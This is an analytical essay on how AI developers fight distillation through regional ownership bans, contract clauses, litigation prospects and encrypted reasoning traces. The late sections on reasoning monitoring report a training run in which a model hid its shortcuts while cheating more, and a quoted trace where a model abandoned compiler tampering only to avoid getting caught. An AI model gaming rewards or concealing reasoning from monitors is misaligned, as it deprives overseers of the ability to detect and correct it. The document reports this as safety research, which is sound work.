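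It is also unclear whether the ban covers companies owned by Chinese citizens living abroad. Suppose a Chinese citizen has lived in Singapore for ten years and owns all of a software company there. EconoTimes describes the test as majority ownership by people or organisations in an unsupported region, which would leave her company eligible. But 72news.ru's *Создатель нейросети Claude запретил доступ компаниям из России* (2026), which draws on a Russian news agency's account of the policy, refers to ownership by citizens of unsupported states, which would exclude it. The legal reason for the rule doesn't settle the question either. China may be able to pressure her through family or property there, but Anthropic's argument was about companies under Chinese control, not all Chinese citizens.

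For employees, the employer matters more than nationality. Kommersant reports that the ban on an organisation applies regardless of where its staff live or what citizenship they hold. An Irish engineer at ByteDance's Dublin office therefore may not use Claude for work, while a Chinese engineer at a German company in Munich may. CNA's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that the US government instead restricted access by nationality in June 2026, ordering Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from two of its models. Both engineers would have lost access to those models under that order.

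Chinese citizens abroad may still have trouble with Anthropic's checks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that some users described losing their accounts after verifying with a Chinese passport, while others kept theirs. These reports don't establish that the passport was the cause, because connecting from an unsupported region can lead to an identity check and is itself a reason for a ban. For example, someone who used Claude while visiting Chengdu might lose their account for that reason and blame the passport.

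OpenAI's check does depend on the country that issued the document. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether someone with a Russian passport was ineligible even if they lived abroad. OpenAI accepts residence permits, so a Russian or Chinese citizen living in France could perhaps qualify with a French permit. However, its published requirements also call for a document from the applicant's "country's government", which could mean the country of citizenship.

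A banned company can also get access to Claude through software built on it. Suppose a Californian firm makes a coding tool that sends programmers' requests to Claude, and ByteDance's Singapore office buys 500 subscriptions. Anthropic's contract is with the Californian firm, but Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Claudes neue Usage Policy* that the usage policy also covers the end users of products that contain Claude. Under the commercial terms, a customer's users must also comply with the Supported Regions Policy, and Anthropic may suspend the customer if any of them breaks it. The toolmaker could therefore lose Claude for all its users because of one buyer whose ownership it never checked. Refusing ByteDance or offering it a different model would be safer.

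OpenAI supervises such businesses differently. From November 20, 2026, it requires advance approval for services that give others direct access to its models, but not for applications that only use a model to provide a function of their own, according to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026). A coding tool would probably be exempt if it offers its own features, but not if it only passes requests through. The approval requirement applies to the intermediary and doesn't restrict who owns the final customer.

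Anthropic's commercial terms restrict who may use Claude, but not who may buy a program written with its help. If a British contractor writes software with Claude and sells it to Tencent, only the contractor is using the service, and the terms give the contractor ownership of the output. Selling Tencent a million of Claude's answers as training data, however, would break a separate clause against helping others to train competing models.

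### Breadth, evasion and privacy

Critics can fairly object that the rule is too broad. It covers a Chinese-owned hotel chain in Portugal, which is unlikely to distil anything, as fully as a laboratory that trains language models. OpenAI instead admits Chinese-owned companies and monitors their use. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*, OpenAI told the Financial Times, after the newspaper contacted it, that it had suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba in June 2026 on suspicion of distillation. Monitoring can therefore catch a suspect, but only after the suspect has had access, and outsiders can't tell how much it had collected by then. Anthropic can refuse the same customer at the start without judging its intentions, which seems to be the better approach for companies that train competing models. The case for refusing the hotels is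 much weaker, because it rests on legal compulsion and military use.

Another objection is that Chinese companies can easily avoid the rule. The Financial Times found that Ant had given employees corporate Claude accounts, which they reached through an internal network connected to its Singapore entity. Five ByteDance employees told the newspaper that the company had begun reimbursing engineers for personal Claude subscriptions, which they used through VPNs, which make a connection appear to come from elsewhere. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* adds that ByteDance itself does not facilitate access. These practices broke Anthropic's terms but not American or Chinese law.

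Anthropic responded by looking for further signs of use in China, such as the time zone set on a user's computer. The time zone could help identify a programmer in Beijing, but not a Chinese-owned company whose staff work in Singapore. The ownership rule lets Anthropic close such a company's account as soon as it learns who owns the company, without first showing that anyone distilled Claude. A Chinese-owned company that depends on Claude therefore risks losing it without warning. The WIRED article *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that Chinese users often complain of sudden suspensions and that many still consider Claude worth the trouble. The rule seems to make access less reliable and more expensive without ending it.

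The ban's effect on distillation also depends on other developers. A Chinese company that loses access to Claude in Singapore can legally buy access to OpenAI's or Google's models there. Both also forbid distillation, but the company would still have an account and a strong teacher model. In 2025 Cook expected Anthropic's decision to raise the question of whether other developers would do the same. As long as they don't, Anthropic loses revenue, its competitors gain customers, and the barred company loses one of several teacher models.

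The loss of privacy affects a wider group of people. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that Persona collects templates of users' facial geometry, which count as biometric data. People cannot change their faces the way they can change a stolen password. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that the US Government Accountability Office has warned about sensitive identity data being concentrated with a few suppliers. The article adds that Anthropic has not disclosed what share of its users will face a check.

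Anthropic replies that it asks for the minimum needed and does not train models on the data. It says Persona stores the documents and selfies under contracts that limit how it may use them. Anthropic can still open the records when needed, for example to review an appeal. These promises limit misuse by the two companies, but they can't rule out a leak. The checks are also poorly matched to the ownership rule. An honest user in Lyon may have to hand over a passport and a face scan, while a Chinese-owned company in Singapore can supply a genuine registration number and a local director's passport without revealing who ultimately owns it. Asking companies to declare their ultimate owners would test the rule more directly and require less biometric data, although a dishonest company could lie.

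## Contract terms that forbid training competing models

OpenAI and Google sell their models to the Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese technology companies, so only a contract term, not a regional block or ownership rule, forbids those customers from collecting answers to train on. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and SpaceX now owns, all prohibit customers from using their models to build competing ones. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition On Competing Model Development*, an entry in a database of online terms, lists similar clauses for 282 of 352 platforms.

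### What the clauses forbid

OpenAI tells ordinary users that they may not "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI", and its *Education Terms* repeat the ban. OpenAI's business agreement also requires customers to stop their own users from doing this. A firm that builds a homework app on OpenAI's models is therefore responsible if a rival developer signs up and trains on the app's answers. The business agreement has a "Permitted Exception". An earlier version, OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023), allowed customers to train models meant mainly to classify or organise data, such as a filter that sorts complaints by subject.

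Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* forbid customers from accessing Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". The full clause, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, also forbids them from supporting anyone else's attempt to do so. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* contains the same restriction, so it also binds companies that buy Claude through Amazon's cloud.

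Google bars customers of its API from using it "to develop models that compete with the Services". Its ban used to be wider. The *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) prohibited using the services they covered to develop any machine learning model. xAI has used the broadest wording of the four. An earlier business version of its *Terms of Service* prohibited helping to develop anything "similar to or competitive with any Service" and explicitly mentioned distillation. xAI prohibits consumers from using the service or its output to develop competing models or services.

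None of these clauses defines competition, which makes them hard to apply to a product that can do almost any task with text. Suppose a hospital uses Claude's answers to train a small model that sorts patients' letters. Anthropic doesn't sell a letter sorter, but Claude can sort letters, and the hospital no longer pays Anthropic for that work. Most people would probably not call the hospital a competitor of Anthropic. A university that releases a free chatbot is a harder case, because the chatbot could draw users away from a paid one, and none of the clauses exempts research or models that earn no money.

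OpenAI's clause restricts the use of output, while Anthropic's restricts access to the service for a forbidden purpose. If a shop used a model to answer customers' questions for two years, kept the answers, and only then decided to train a competing model on them, the training would clearly break OpenAI's rule. Under Anthropic's wording, the shop could argue that it had no such purpose when it accessed Claude.

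### Breach of contract

A developer that sues for breach has to show that the defendant accepted the terms and broke them, and that the developer suffered a loss. Acceptance is the easiest of these to show. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025), the main legal study of these clauses, explains that American courts generally enforce terms that a user has clicked to accept. Anthropic requires this click when someone opens a Claude account. ChatGPT's login page instead displays a notice that its terms apply, which courts treat as a weaker form of agreement.

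Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* points out that a breach is harder to prove when a distiller spreads its requests over many accounts and intermediaries, because the developer has to establish who acted, through which account, with what intent and with what harm. The loss is also difficult to measure, because the distiller paid for its tokens like any other customer. The developer would need to show that it lost sales to the rival model because of the copied answers.

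Even a developer that proves all this could lose because of the doctrine of preemption. Contract law in the United States is state law, and federal copyright law overrides state claims that amount to copyright under another name. The rationale is that Congress deliberately left some material free to copy, and a company should not be able to restrict that copying by posting terms on a website.

The closest precedent is a lawsuit by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, which accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and in 2022 a federal appeals court in New York held that copyright law preempted its claim. Henderson and Lemley consider this "almost exactly the same scenario" as distillation, since AI developers probably don't own their models' outputs either. In 2024 a federal judge in California relied on related grounds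 to reject claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that had scraped its public posts.

Other courts disagree. Since an influential 1996 ruling, several have held that a contract differs from copyright because the parties agreed to it, reasoning that would protect nearly any contract claim from preemption. Parker reports in *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* that a federal court in California also found that copyright law did not preempt claims including breach of contract in Reddit's suit over the use of its content. Anthropic, the defendant, would benefit from the same reasoning if it sued a distiller. The result of such a suit may depend heavily on which court hears it.

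Competition law is another risk. Henderson and Lemley note that a company is generally free to choose its customers, but courts are more suspicious when it sells only to buyers who promise not to compete. By that logic, Anthropic takes less legal risk by refusing to serve a rival than by serving it and restricting what the rival may do with the answers.

### Copyright, trade secrets and hacking

To sue for copyright infringement, a developer must own a copyright in the text that the distiller copied. American copyright requires a human author. In 2023 the US Copyright Office gave the example of a person who asks an AI system for a poem about copyright law in Shakespeare's style. That person is not the poem's author, because the system determines the rhymes and the words. The company that trained the system has an even weaker claim to a particular poem. OpenAI also assigns any rights it has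 in the output to the user, and Google disclaims ownership. Anthropic assigns its rights only if the user complies with its terms, so it could argue that a distiller never received them, but this matters only if Anthropic had rights in the output to begin with. A copyright in the model's weights wouldn't help, because a distiller never copies them.

Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and the owner must show that the defendant obtained it by improper means. But developers sell their models' answers to anyone with an account, and the law expressly permits reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it functions. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, from the law firm Beck Reed Riden, raises the question of how to characterise what a distiller extracts, given that API access is enough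 to extract it. Sarah Tishler, a partner at the firm, told the New York Times in June 2026 that it was "not clear" whether distillation is illegal (Beck Reed Riden, *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas of AI Distillation*). LawAI, a research group on AI law, considers a trade secret claim very unlikely to succeed on the facts that the developers allege. A raw reasoning trace would be a better candidate for protection than an answer, because the developer does try to keep it from customers.

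The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, applies to people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. For years many courts let companies use it against anyone who broke a website's rules. The Supreme Court ended this in 2021, when it held in *Van Buren v. United States* that a user with lawful access to a database does not break the law merely by using that access for a forbidden purpose. A customer who opens an account honestly and trains a competing model on the answers is in a similar position.

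LawAI thinks that using false identities, misrepresented credentials or other ways round access limits could expose a customer to a civil or criminal claim. *License to Distill*, an analysis by the investment firm Variant, similarly distinguishes users whom the developer has banned. The strongest case would therefore be against a company that Anthropic had banned by name and that returned under a false name. The ownership rule also has a legal use because it gives Chinese-controlled companies notice that they have no permission to use Claude, although a court might still regard it as just another contract term.

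How a distiller gains access to the teacher model may therefore matter more than the training. *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) similarly concludes that the legal stakes depend on how the distiller gained access and what limits applied.

### Lawsuits so far

Henderson and Lemley found that no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over a breach of its terms of use. None of the four developers appears to have sued a distiller since.

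The closest thing to a test case is a suit filed in February 2025 by a smaller company, OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, against its Canadian competitor Pathway Medical. Patently-O's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025) says the complaint treated extracting data from a generative AI system as trade secret theft and breach of contract. IIPLA's *Policy Experts Urge Measured Response to Chinese AI Model Distillation Practices* mentions a trade secret suit over jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) that settled before the court reached the merits. That settlement left the legal question open.

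Henderson and Lemley suggest that the large developers have a reason to avoid court. These developers collected much of their own training data from other people's websites, sometimes perhaps against those sites' terms. If OpenAI persuaded a court that such terms are binding, website owners could cite the ruling against OpenAI. If OpenAI lost, all its customers would learn that the clause is weak. Closing an account is quicker and carries neither risk, but it works only until the customer finds another way to get access.

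### Recorded exchanges and public datasets

Resellers in China sell recorded exchanges with AI models. If a Beijing laboratory buys a million exchanges with a developer's model this way, and has never opened an account with the developer or accepted its terms, the developer cannot sue it for breach of contract. Unlike a copyright, a contract can be enforced only against the people who made it.

The developer could sue the seller instead, if it can find one worth the effort. Henderson and Lemley doubt that even this would work, because AI companies generally let users share outputs. That seems too pessimistic for Anthropic, whose commercial customers promise not to support anyone else's attempt to train a competing model. If the laboratory commissioned the exchanges and knew that the seller was breaking a contract, the developer might also accuse the laboratory of tortious interference, or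 wrongfully causing someone to break an agreement. Reddit's claim of this type against Anthropic was among those that survived the preemption argument. A laboratory that bought a finished dataset from a stranger would be much harder to sue successfully.

A linguist who collects 100,000 of ChatGPT's answers for a study of style and posts them online has not developed a competing model, which is what OpenAI's clause forbids. She might have broken a separate rule against extracting output automatically if she ran a program on the ChatGPT website rather than using the API, which exists for automated requests. Under Anthropic's terms, posting a similar dataset would probably count as supporting a competitor if she made it for a rival laboratory, but a court might hesitate to say so if she published it for other linguists.

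A start-up that downloads another user's dataset of OpenAI outputs and trains a chatbot on it has made no promise to OpenAI about those outputs. Even if the start-up has its own OpenAI account, the ban on training competing models may cover only the output it received itself, because OpenAI's terms treat other users' output separately. OpenAI would also struggle to get the dataset taken down, since the usual procedure for removing material from websites requires a copyright. Meta tried that procedure in 2023 when unofficial copies of its Llama model appeared online, but gave up after the copies spread and people began to contest its requests.

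### Distillation between American companies

Musk admitted under oath, during cross-examination, that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*). According to AI Central's *Access Revoked*, he acknowledged that xAI had used OpenAI's models to generate training data and called the practice an industry standard. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* describes this as an admission that xAI violated OpenAI's terms, which it says resemble xAI's own. The testimony is good evidence that the distillation happened. No court seems to have decided whether it was an enforceable breach, and these accounts don't establish how much the distillation improved Grok, xAI's model.

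On paper, xAI would be a much better defendant than a Chinese laboratory because it is in the United States, its owner can afford to pay damages, and Musk has conceded the central fact. OpenAI appears not to have sued over the matter and to have used its power as a supplier instead. On August 28, 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the coding tool Cursor, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor with its models and proposed November 12 as the end date.

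Distillation was only one of OpenAI's reasons. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, citing Musk's testimony and an earlier broken contract at Twitter, which Musk had bought. Its agreement with Cursor gave it only a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. It also said it had a new level of accountability for how customers used its upcoming model, Astra. Musk was already suing OpenAI over its conversion to a for-profit company, so it is hard to tell how much distillation mattered.

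The withdrawal was also a mild penalty. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served about 5% of the tool's user traffic. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that developers could still use the models in Cursor with their own API keys or through a cloud company. Musk replied that he "couldn't care less".

Anthropic has also cut off American companies. In June 2025 it restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Two months later, according to AI Central, it revoked OpenAI's API access after finding that OpenAI employees had used Claude for internal benchmarking before a major launch. Anthropic evidently reads its ban on building competing products broadly, since comparing a rival's model with one's own is not distillation. Yet developers seem able to tolerate a competitor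 that is also a large customer. On the day OpenAI announced its break with Cursor, Anthropic promised to devote more computing power to Claude in Cursor, although Cursor's engineers were by then also working on Grok products.

Henderson and Lemley cite a news report that a prominent researcher left Google because it had trained a model on ChatGPT's outputs. Google denied doing so, and the researcher later returned. If Musk is even partly right that everyone distils other companies' models, American developers object to distillation mainly when rivals distil theirs.

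### The charge of hypocrisy

Critics say these companies have no right to complain, because they trained their own models on other people's work without asking. SpicyIP's *Discussing Lemley and Henderson's "The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions"* (2025) quotes the two scholars on the "certain hypocrisy" of calling it fair use to train on the public's data while trying to stop others from doing the same. Planet Earth and Beyond's *AI "Distillation Attacks" Are Profoundly Stupid* makes the point more harshly, citing Anthropic's download of millions of pirated books. Authors and publishers are still suing. According to Law360's *Anthropic Pilfered Elvis Presley Songs To Train AI, Suit Says*, the owners of 274 songs recorded by Presley want nearly $50 million from Anthropic over the use of their lyrics. Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*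 reports similar claims against the companies behind Grok.

AI developers trained their models on copyrighted text such as novels, but they probably have no copyright in the model answers they want to control. In this respect the comparison is worse for them than critics usually say, because the law may leave those answers free for anyone to use.

The developers' best reply to the charge of hypocrisy is that some distillers gained access by deception. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports both the charge and Anthropic's allegation that three Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts. Someone who opens an account under a false name, after the company has refused to serve them, has lied to get a service, which is wrong even if nobody owns the answers. A distiller also uses the answers to build a direct substitute for the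 product it bought, and Anthropic says this takes a fraction of the time and cost of independent development. A chatbot trained on a million novels is not usually a substitute for any one of them, though many novelists would dispute that.

This reply is convincing against covert campaigns, but it is a much weaker defence of the clause itself, which also binds customers who gave their real names and paid their bills. It also doesn't fully distinguish the developers from the distillers, because Reddit and others accuse AI companies of taking data against website owners' stated wishes. If the developers have treated authors badly, that is a reason to compensate the authors, but it doesn't entitle a third company to commit fraud.

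### Effects on research

Henderson and Lemley argue that restrictive terms deter good-faith research. Their clearest example is a clause about copyright infringement rather than a ban on training competing models. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, warned users that if they infringed someone else's copyright and it cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". At the time, researchers were testing whether image models reproduce copyrighted pictures, which they could hardly do without generating some. Midjourney removed the sentence after the researchers complained.

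There is less evidence that the competitor-training clauses themselves have stopped research. Lambert recalls that academics worried about breaking them, but many went ahead. Stanford trained Alpaca on OpenAI's outputs, and other groups have released large public datasets of them, including one with a million logged ChatGPT conversations. However, published work can't show how many people the clauses deterred from starting a study. Guan's *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation* describes a "haze of uncertainty" around distillation and argues that the uncertainty itself has a chilling effect.

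These terms probably have the most effect on people who try to follow the rules. A university with a legal department may refuse to release a model trained on Claude's answers, while an anonymous developer posts one without reading the terms. Researchers also need their accounts to study the newest closed models, so a ban could end a project even without a lawsuit. OpenAI has threatened to ban users who tried to make its models reveal their hidden reasoning, which safety researchers might also want to examine.

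## Withholding the raw reasoning trace

Withholding raw reasoning traces stops a distiller from training on them, even if it breaks its contract or uses a reseller to hide its identity. OpenAI has kept raw reasoning traces from customers since September 2024, when it released o1, its first reasoning model. Google and Anthropic showed raw traces at first but stopped in 2025.

### From o1 to Fable 5.1

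On a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with a single attempt at each. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 12%.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) showed how an early version of the model reasoned through several problems, but announced that users would see only a model-written summary. OpenAI said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the chance to monitor the model through its reasoning. It acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages and tried to offset some of them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

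By contrast, the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed users the whole trace when it released R1 in January 2025. R1 was an open-weight model, so anyone running it could see its traces anyway. The essay *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* notes that DeepSeek's R1 paper explained how a smaller model can learn from a stronger one's reasoning. OpenAI has since accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models to create R1, although OpenAI was already withholding o1's raw traces at the time.

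R1's release did not lead the American developers to open their own traces. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models return a summary. Anthropic released the first of these models in May 2025, the same month Google replaced Gemini's raw traces with summaries. OpenAI kept using summaries for o3 and o4-mini, the successors to o1, and added encrypted traces.

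Anthropic then tightened its policy in steps. The summaries from its earlier Claude 4 models began with a few lines of more detailed reasoning, which helped developers improve their prompts. Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, summarises its reasoning from the first token. Since Claude Opus 4.7, new models have returned no readable reasoning unless the customer asks for it. According to Anthropic, several recent models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning as part of the answer. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic added a further restriction called preserved thinking.

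### What Claude, GPT and Gemini return now

No setting in Anthropic's API returns the raw trace. By default, current Claude models such as Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 return an empty reasoning field. Customers can change a setting to fill the field with a summary of the trace, written by a different model. In both cases the reply also includes an encrypted trace, which Anthropic calls a signature. A newer option, still in beta, shows only progress updates, which are notes of a sentence or two that some Claude models write for the user between the steps of a long task.

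OpenAI doesn't return raw reasoning from its GPT models either. Customers can request a concise or detailed summary, and can also request the trace in encrypted form.

Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement. Each step of Gemini's reasoning comes with an encrypted signature, even when the model has reasoned very little. A summary is optional and may be empty if the customer has not enabled summaries or the model did too little reasoning to summarise.

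### One request, step by step

Suppose a programmer's coding tool asks Claude to find out why a login test fails after a server has run for an hour. Claude writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning. It considers a memory fault, rejects the idea, and suspects instead that the program never renews an expired login. It then asks the tool to open the file that handles logins.

Anthropic's servers leave the raw reasoning out of the reply. If the customer has asked for a summary, a second model summarises the trace in perhaps 100 tokens. The reply also contains the encrypted trace, which the tool can store but can't read, and Claude's request for the file.

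Claude keeps no memory of this exchange, so the tool's next request has to contain the whole conversation: the original question, Claude's request, the contents of the file and the encrypted trace. The servers decrypt the trace and give Claude its earlier reasoning along with the file, so it can check its suspicion. Without the trace, the conversation would show that Claude had asked for the file but not why, and Claude might have to work out the problem again. Anthropic therefore requires customers to send the trace back unchanged while a task like this is under way.

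Anthropic's documentation describes the signature as an encrypted copy of the reasoning, while Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) calls it a reference that the API uses to look up the reasoning. The result is the same for the customer.

If Claude's request for the file takes 50 tokens, Anthropic charges for 3,050 output tokens, 3,000 of them for the reasoning trace. The customer can read only the request and a 100-token summary of the trace. Once the tool has sent the trace back, Anthropic also counts it as input to the next step.

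OpenAI can store the conversation on its own servers, so the customer doesn't have to keep the trace and send it back. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* presents encrypted reasoning as an option for customers who can't use the API that way. According to Google Cloud, some Gemini models are stricter and reject requests that lack the signatures, even at the lowest thinking setting.

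Encryption also lets a developer decide which of its models can read a trace. If the programmer switches from Opus 5.5 to the stronger Fable 5.1 halfway through the task, Fable can read the earlier reasoning. If the programmer switches from Fable to Opus, the API drops Fable's trace and Opus continues without it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* lists protections against distillation, including limits on passing reasoning from stronger models to weaker ones with weaker safeguards.

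### Preserved thinking

Anthropic reports that some companies recovered hidden traces despite the encryption. To make this harder, it introduced preserved thinking, which ties each encrypted trace to the conversation that produced it, so that the trace is useful for continuing that conversation and little else. If a customer sends back a trace with a conversation that doesn't match, the API returns an error. Customers can instead have the API discard the trace and let the model continue without it.

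The measure covers every API account for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only accounts created on or after August 31, 2026 for Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic says it began with new accounts because it sees most distillation there. That is plausible, since an extraction campaign that keeps losing accounts to bans must keep opening new ones.

The measure also affects honest developers, because a lot of software changes earlier parts of a conversation for good reasons. A coding tool may shorten a long conversation to save space, insert a reminder, or give the model a new tool halfway through. Anthropic offers its own ways of shortening conversations and changing tools, but developers have to rewrite their software to use them. Discarding the traces avoids the errors in the meantime, but it can greatly increase output tokens. Users of Anthropic's own apps don't have to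 change anything.

On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Anthropic also ties each trace to the account that created it and any linked accounts. This is meant to protect privacy, since an encrypted trace may contain personal information that a programmer can't see when sharing a record of the conversation with someone else. It is also meant to stop distillers from moving the traces they have collected to new accounts after a ban.

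### Competition and unsafe text

Anthropic says it encrypts traces to prevent distillation. When OpenAI explained in 2024 why it hid them, it mentioned only "competitive advantage", but *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* takes this to include protection from distillation. That interpretation is probably right, because a competitor could get some ideas from reading a few traces but would gain far more by training on millions of them.

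Raw traces can also contain text that a business would not want its customers to read. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* warns that the reasoning of gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models, may include harmful material or reveal the instructions a business has given the model. A shop's AI assistant might write in its trace that it may offer a 20% refund but should try 10% first. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, saw safety and compliance with OpenAI's policies as one of the company's two main reasons for hiding o1's reasoning. Anthropic sometimes returns parts of a trace only in encrypted form for safety reasons.

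The risk of unsafe text is a good reason to keep raw reasoning from the public, but not from the companies that build software on the model. A company could receive the trace, use it to find faults, and keep it off its customers' screens. OpenAI asks businesses that run gpt-oss to do this, and provides the raw trace for analysis and safety research. It had little choice about providing the trace, because gpt-oss is open-weight. Still, if it trusts these businesses to handle raw reasoning from gpt-oss, unsafe text can't be its main reason for withholding its closed models' reasoning from similar businesses, and competition is a better explanation.

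Claude returns an empty reasoning field by default. Anthropic says the main benefit is speed, because the answer can start sooner when the servers don't send a summary of the reasoning first. The default does little to stop distillation, since any customer can turn the summaries on.

### Keeping the trace useful for monitoring

OpenAI's 2024 explanation dealt mostly with safety. A developer can read a trace for signs that the model is manipulating a user or cheating at its task, but only if the model writes its reasoning freely. Training the model to make its trace polite and presentable might teach it to leave out those signs. OpenAI therefore decided not to train the model to follow company policies or please users in its trace. It also didn't want to show users reasoning written without this training, so it hid the trace.

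Reading the trace can save a lot of work. OpenAI gives the example of a model that writes more than 10,000 lines of complex code. A person can't realistically check that much code for hidden cheating, but the model may state its plan to cheat in one sentence of its reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and answers. According to *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's review of that model's safety report, Google calls reasoning monitoring one of its most effective techniques.

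Penalising a model's reasoning trace during training can lead the model to leave more out of it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. A shortcut here is a way to earn the reward without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

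*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further results from Google's full safety report. Words associated with cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions became 26% more common, so the model was probably cheating more and admitting it less. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which makes the penalty the likely cause. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

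Google's result is strong evidence against penalising the trace, but weaker evidence for hiding it from customers. A developer could show customers the raw trace without ever training on it. The danger is that customers would complain about what they read and the developer would then tidy it up. DeepSeek did a mild version of this when it rewarded R1 during training for keeping its reasoning in one language, which made the trace easier to read but slightly reduced the model's performance. Hiding the trace reduces this pressure, though a developer that shows the trace could also decline to change it.

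Google says it avoids training its models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning, and it urges other developers to keep reasoning transparent. It means transparent to people monitoring for misbehaviour, since its own customers get only summaries. Anthropic ties traces to conversations and accounts, but it could monitor the reasoning just as well without doing so. Those restrictions make sense only as a way to guard against outsiders who collect traces and, to some extent, to protect customers' privacy.

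### The cost to customers

A developer who builds on a model often needs to know why it did something. If a coding agent deletes the wrong folder, the log shows the command but not whether the agent misread the instruction, confused two similar names, or decided that the folder was no longer needed. Each cause calls for a different fix. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes searching the session logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for the model's reasoning and finding a 600-character signature but no text. A company that has to explain an agent's actions to an auditor would have the same problem.

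Anthropic says that summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning. A summary may well be enough to show that Claude confused two folders. But the customer can't compare the summary with the original, and the model that writes it could leave out an important detail. McCanna also says that customers need an enterprise agreement to get the full reasoning. According to Anthropic's current documentation, no display setting returns it, but that doesn't rule out private arrangements with some large customers.

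OpenAI's API has also sometimes failed to return summaries. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's forum from August 2025, a developer who had asked for detailed summaries reported that one o3 reply contained 12 empty ones. Another thread, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, describes a fault in 2026 that left concise summaries empty on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini. A reply confirmed the fault and said OpenAI's team had been told. The other summary settings still worked, so this looks like an ordinary software error, but customers who relied on the concise setting lost the only reasoning they could read.

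Even the raw trace would be an imperfect record of why a model acted. In Google's run, the model failed to mention about one in nine shortcuts at the start of training, before the penalty had degraded the trace. An auditor who read every word would have missed those but found the rest, some of which a short summary might leave out.

Customers also have to trust the developer's count of the reasoning tokens, since they can't count the tokens themselves. They can limit the bill by lowering the model's reasoning effort or capping the length of its output, and they can compare the cost of the same task on different models. None of these precautions would reveal a mistake in the count.

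Asking for the reasoning in the answer isn't a safe workaround for customers, because recent Claude models may treat the request as an attempt at extraction. A teacher who asks for a worked solution to an equation should still get one, since the working is part of what she wants. But if a programmer asks Claude to write out everything it thought before it deleted a folder, the request looks much like a distiller's. Anthropic advises customers in this position to read the summary of the reasoning instead.

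Hiding the trace makes debugging harder for honest customers, which may be justified if a student model learns much less without its teacher's reasoning. But if the student learns almost as much from answers and summaries, hiding the trace mostly hurts honest customers. A company that needs the full trace can use an open-weight model such as gpt-oss or R1, but it gives up the abilities of the strongest closed models.

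### Outside researchers and special access

Hiding traces also leaves the developer as the main judge of its own model's reasoning. In his review of Google's safety report, thezvi quotes a line from Gemini 4 Argon, apparently from its reasoning, about a plan to tamper with a compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run. The stated reason for dropping the plan was that it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". This is worrying because that reason seems to be about getting caught rather than about doing wrong. Outsiders can discuss the line only because someone with access to it chose to publish it.

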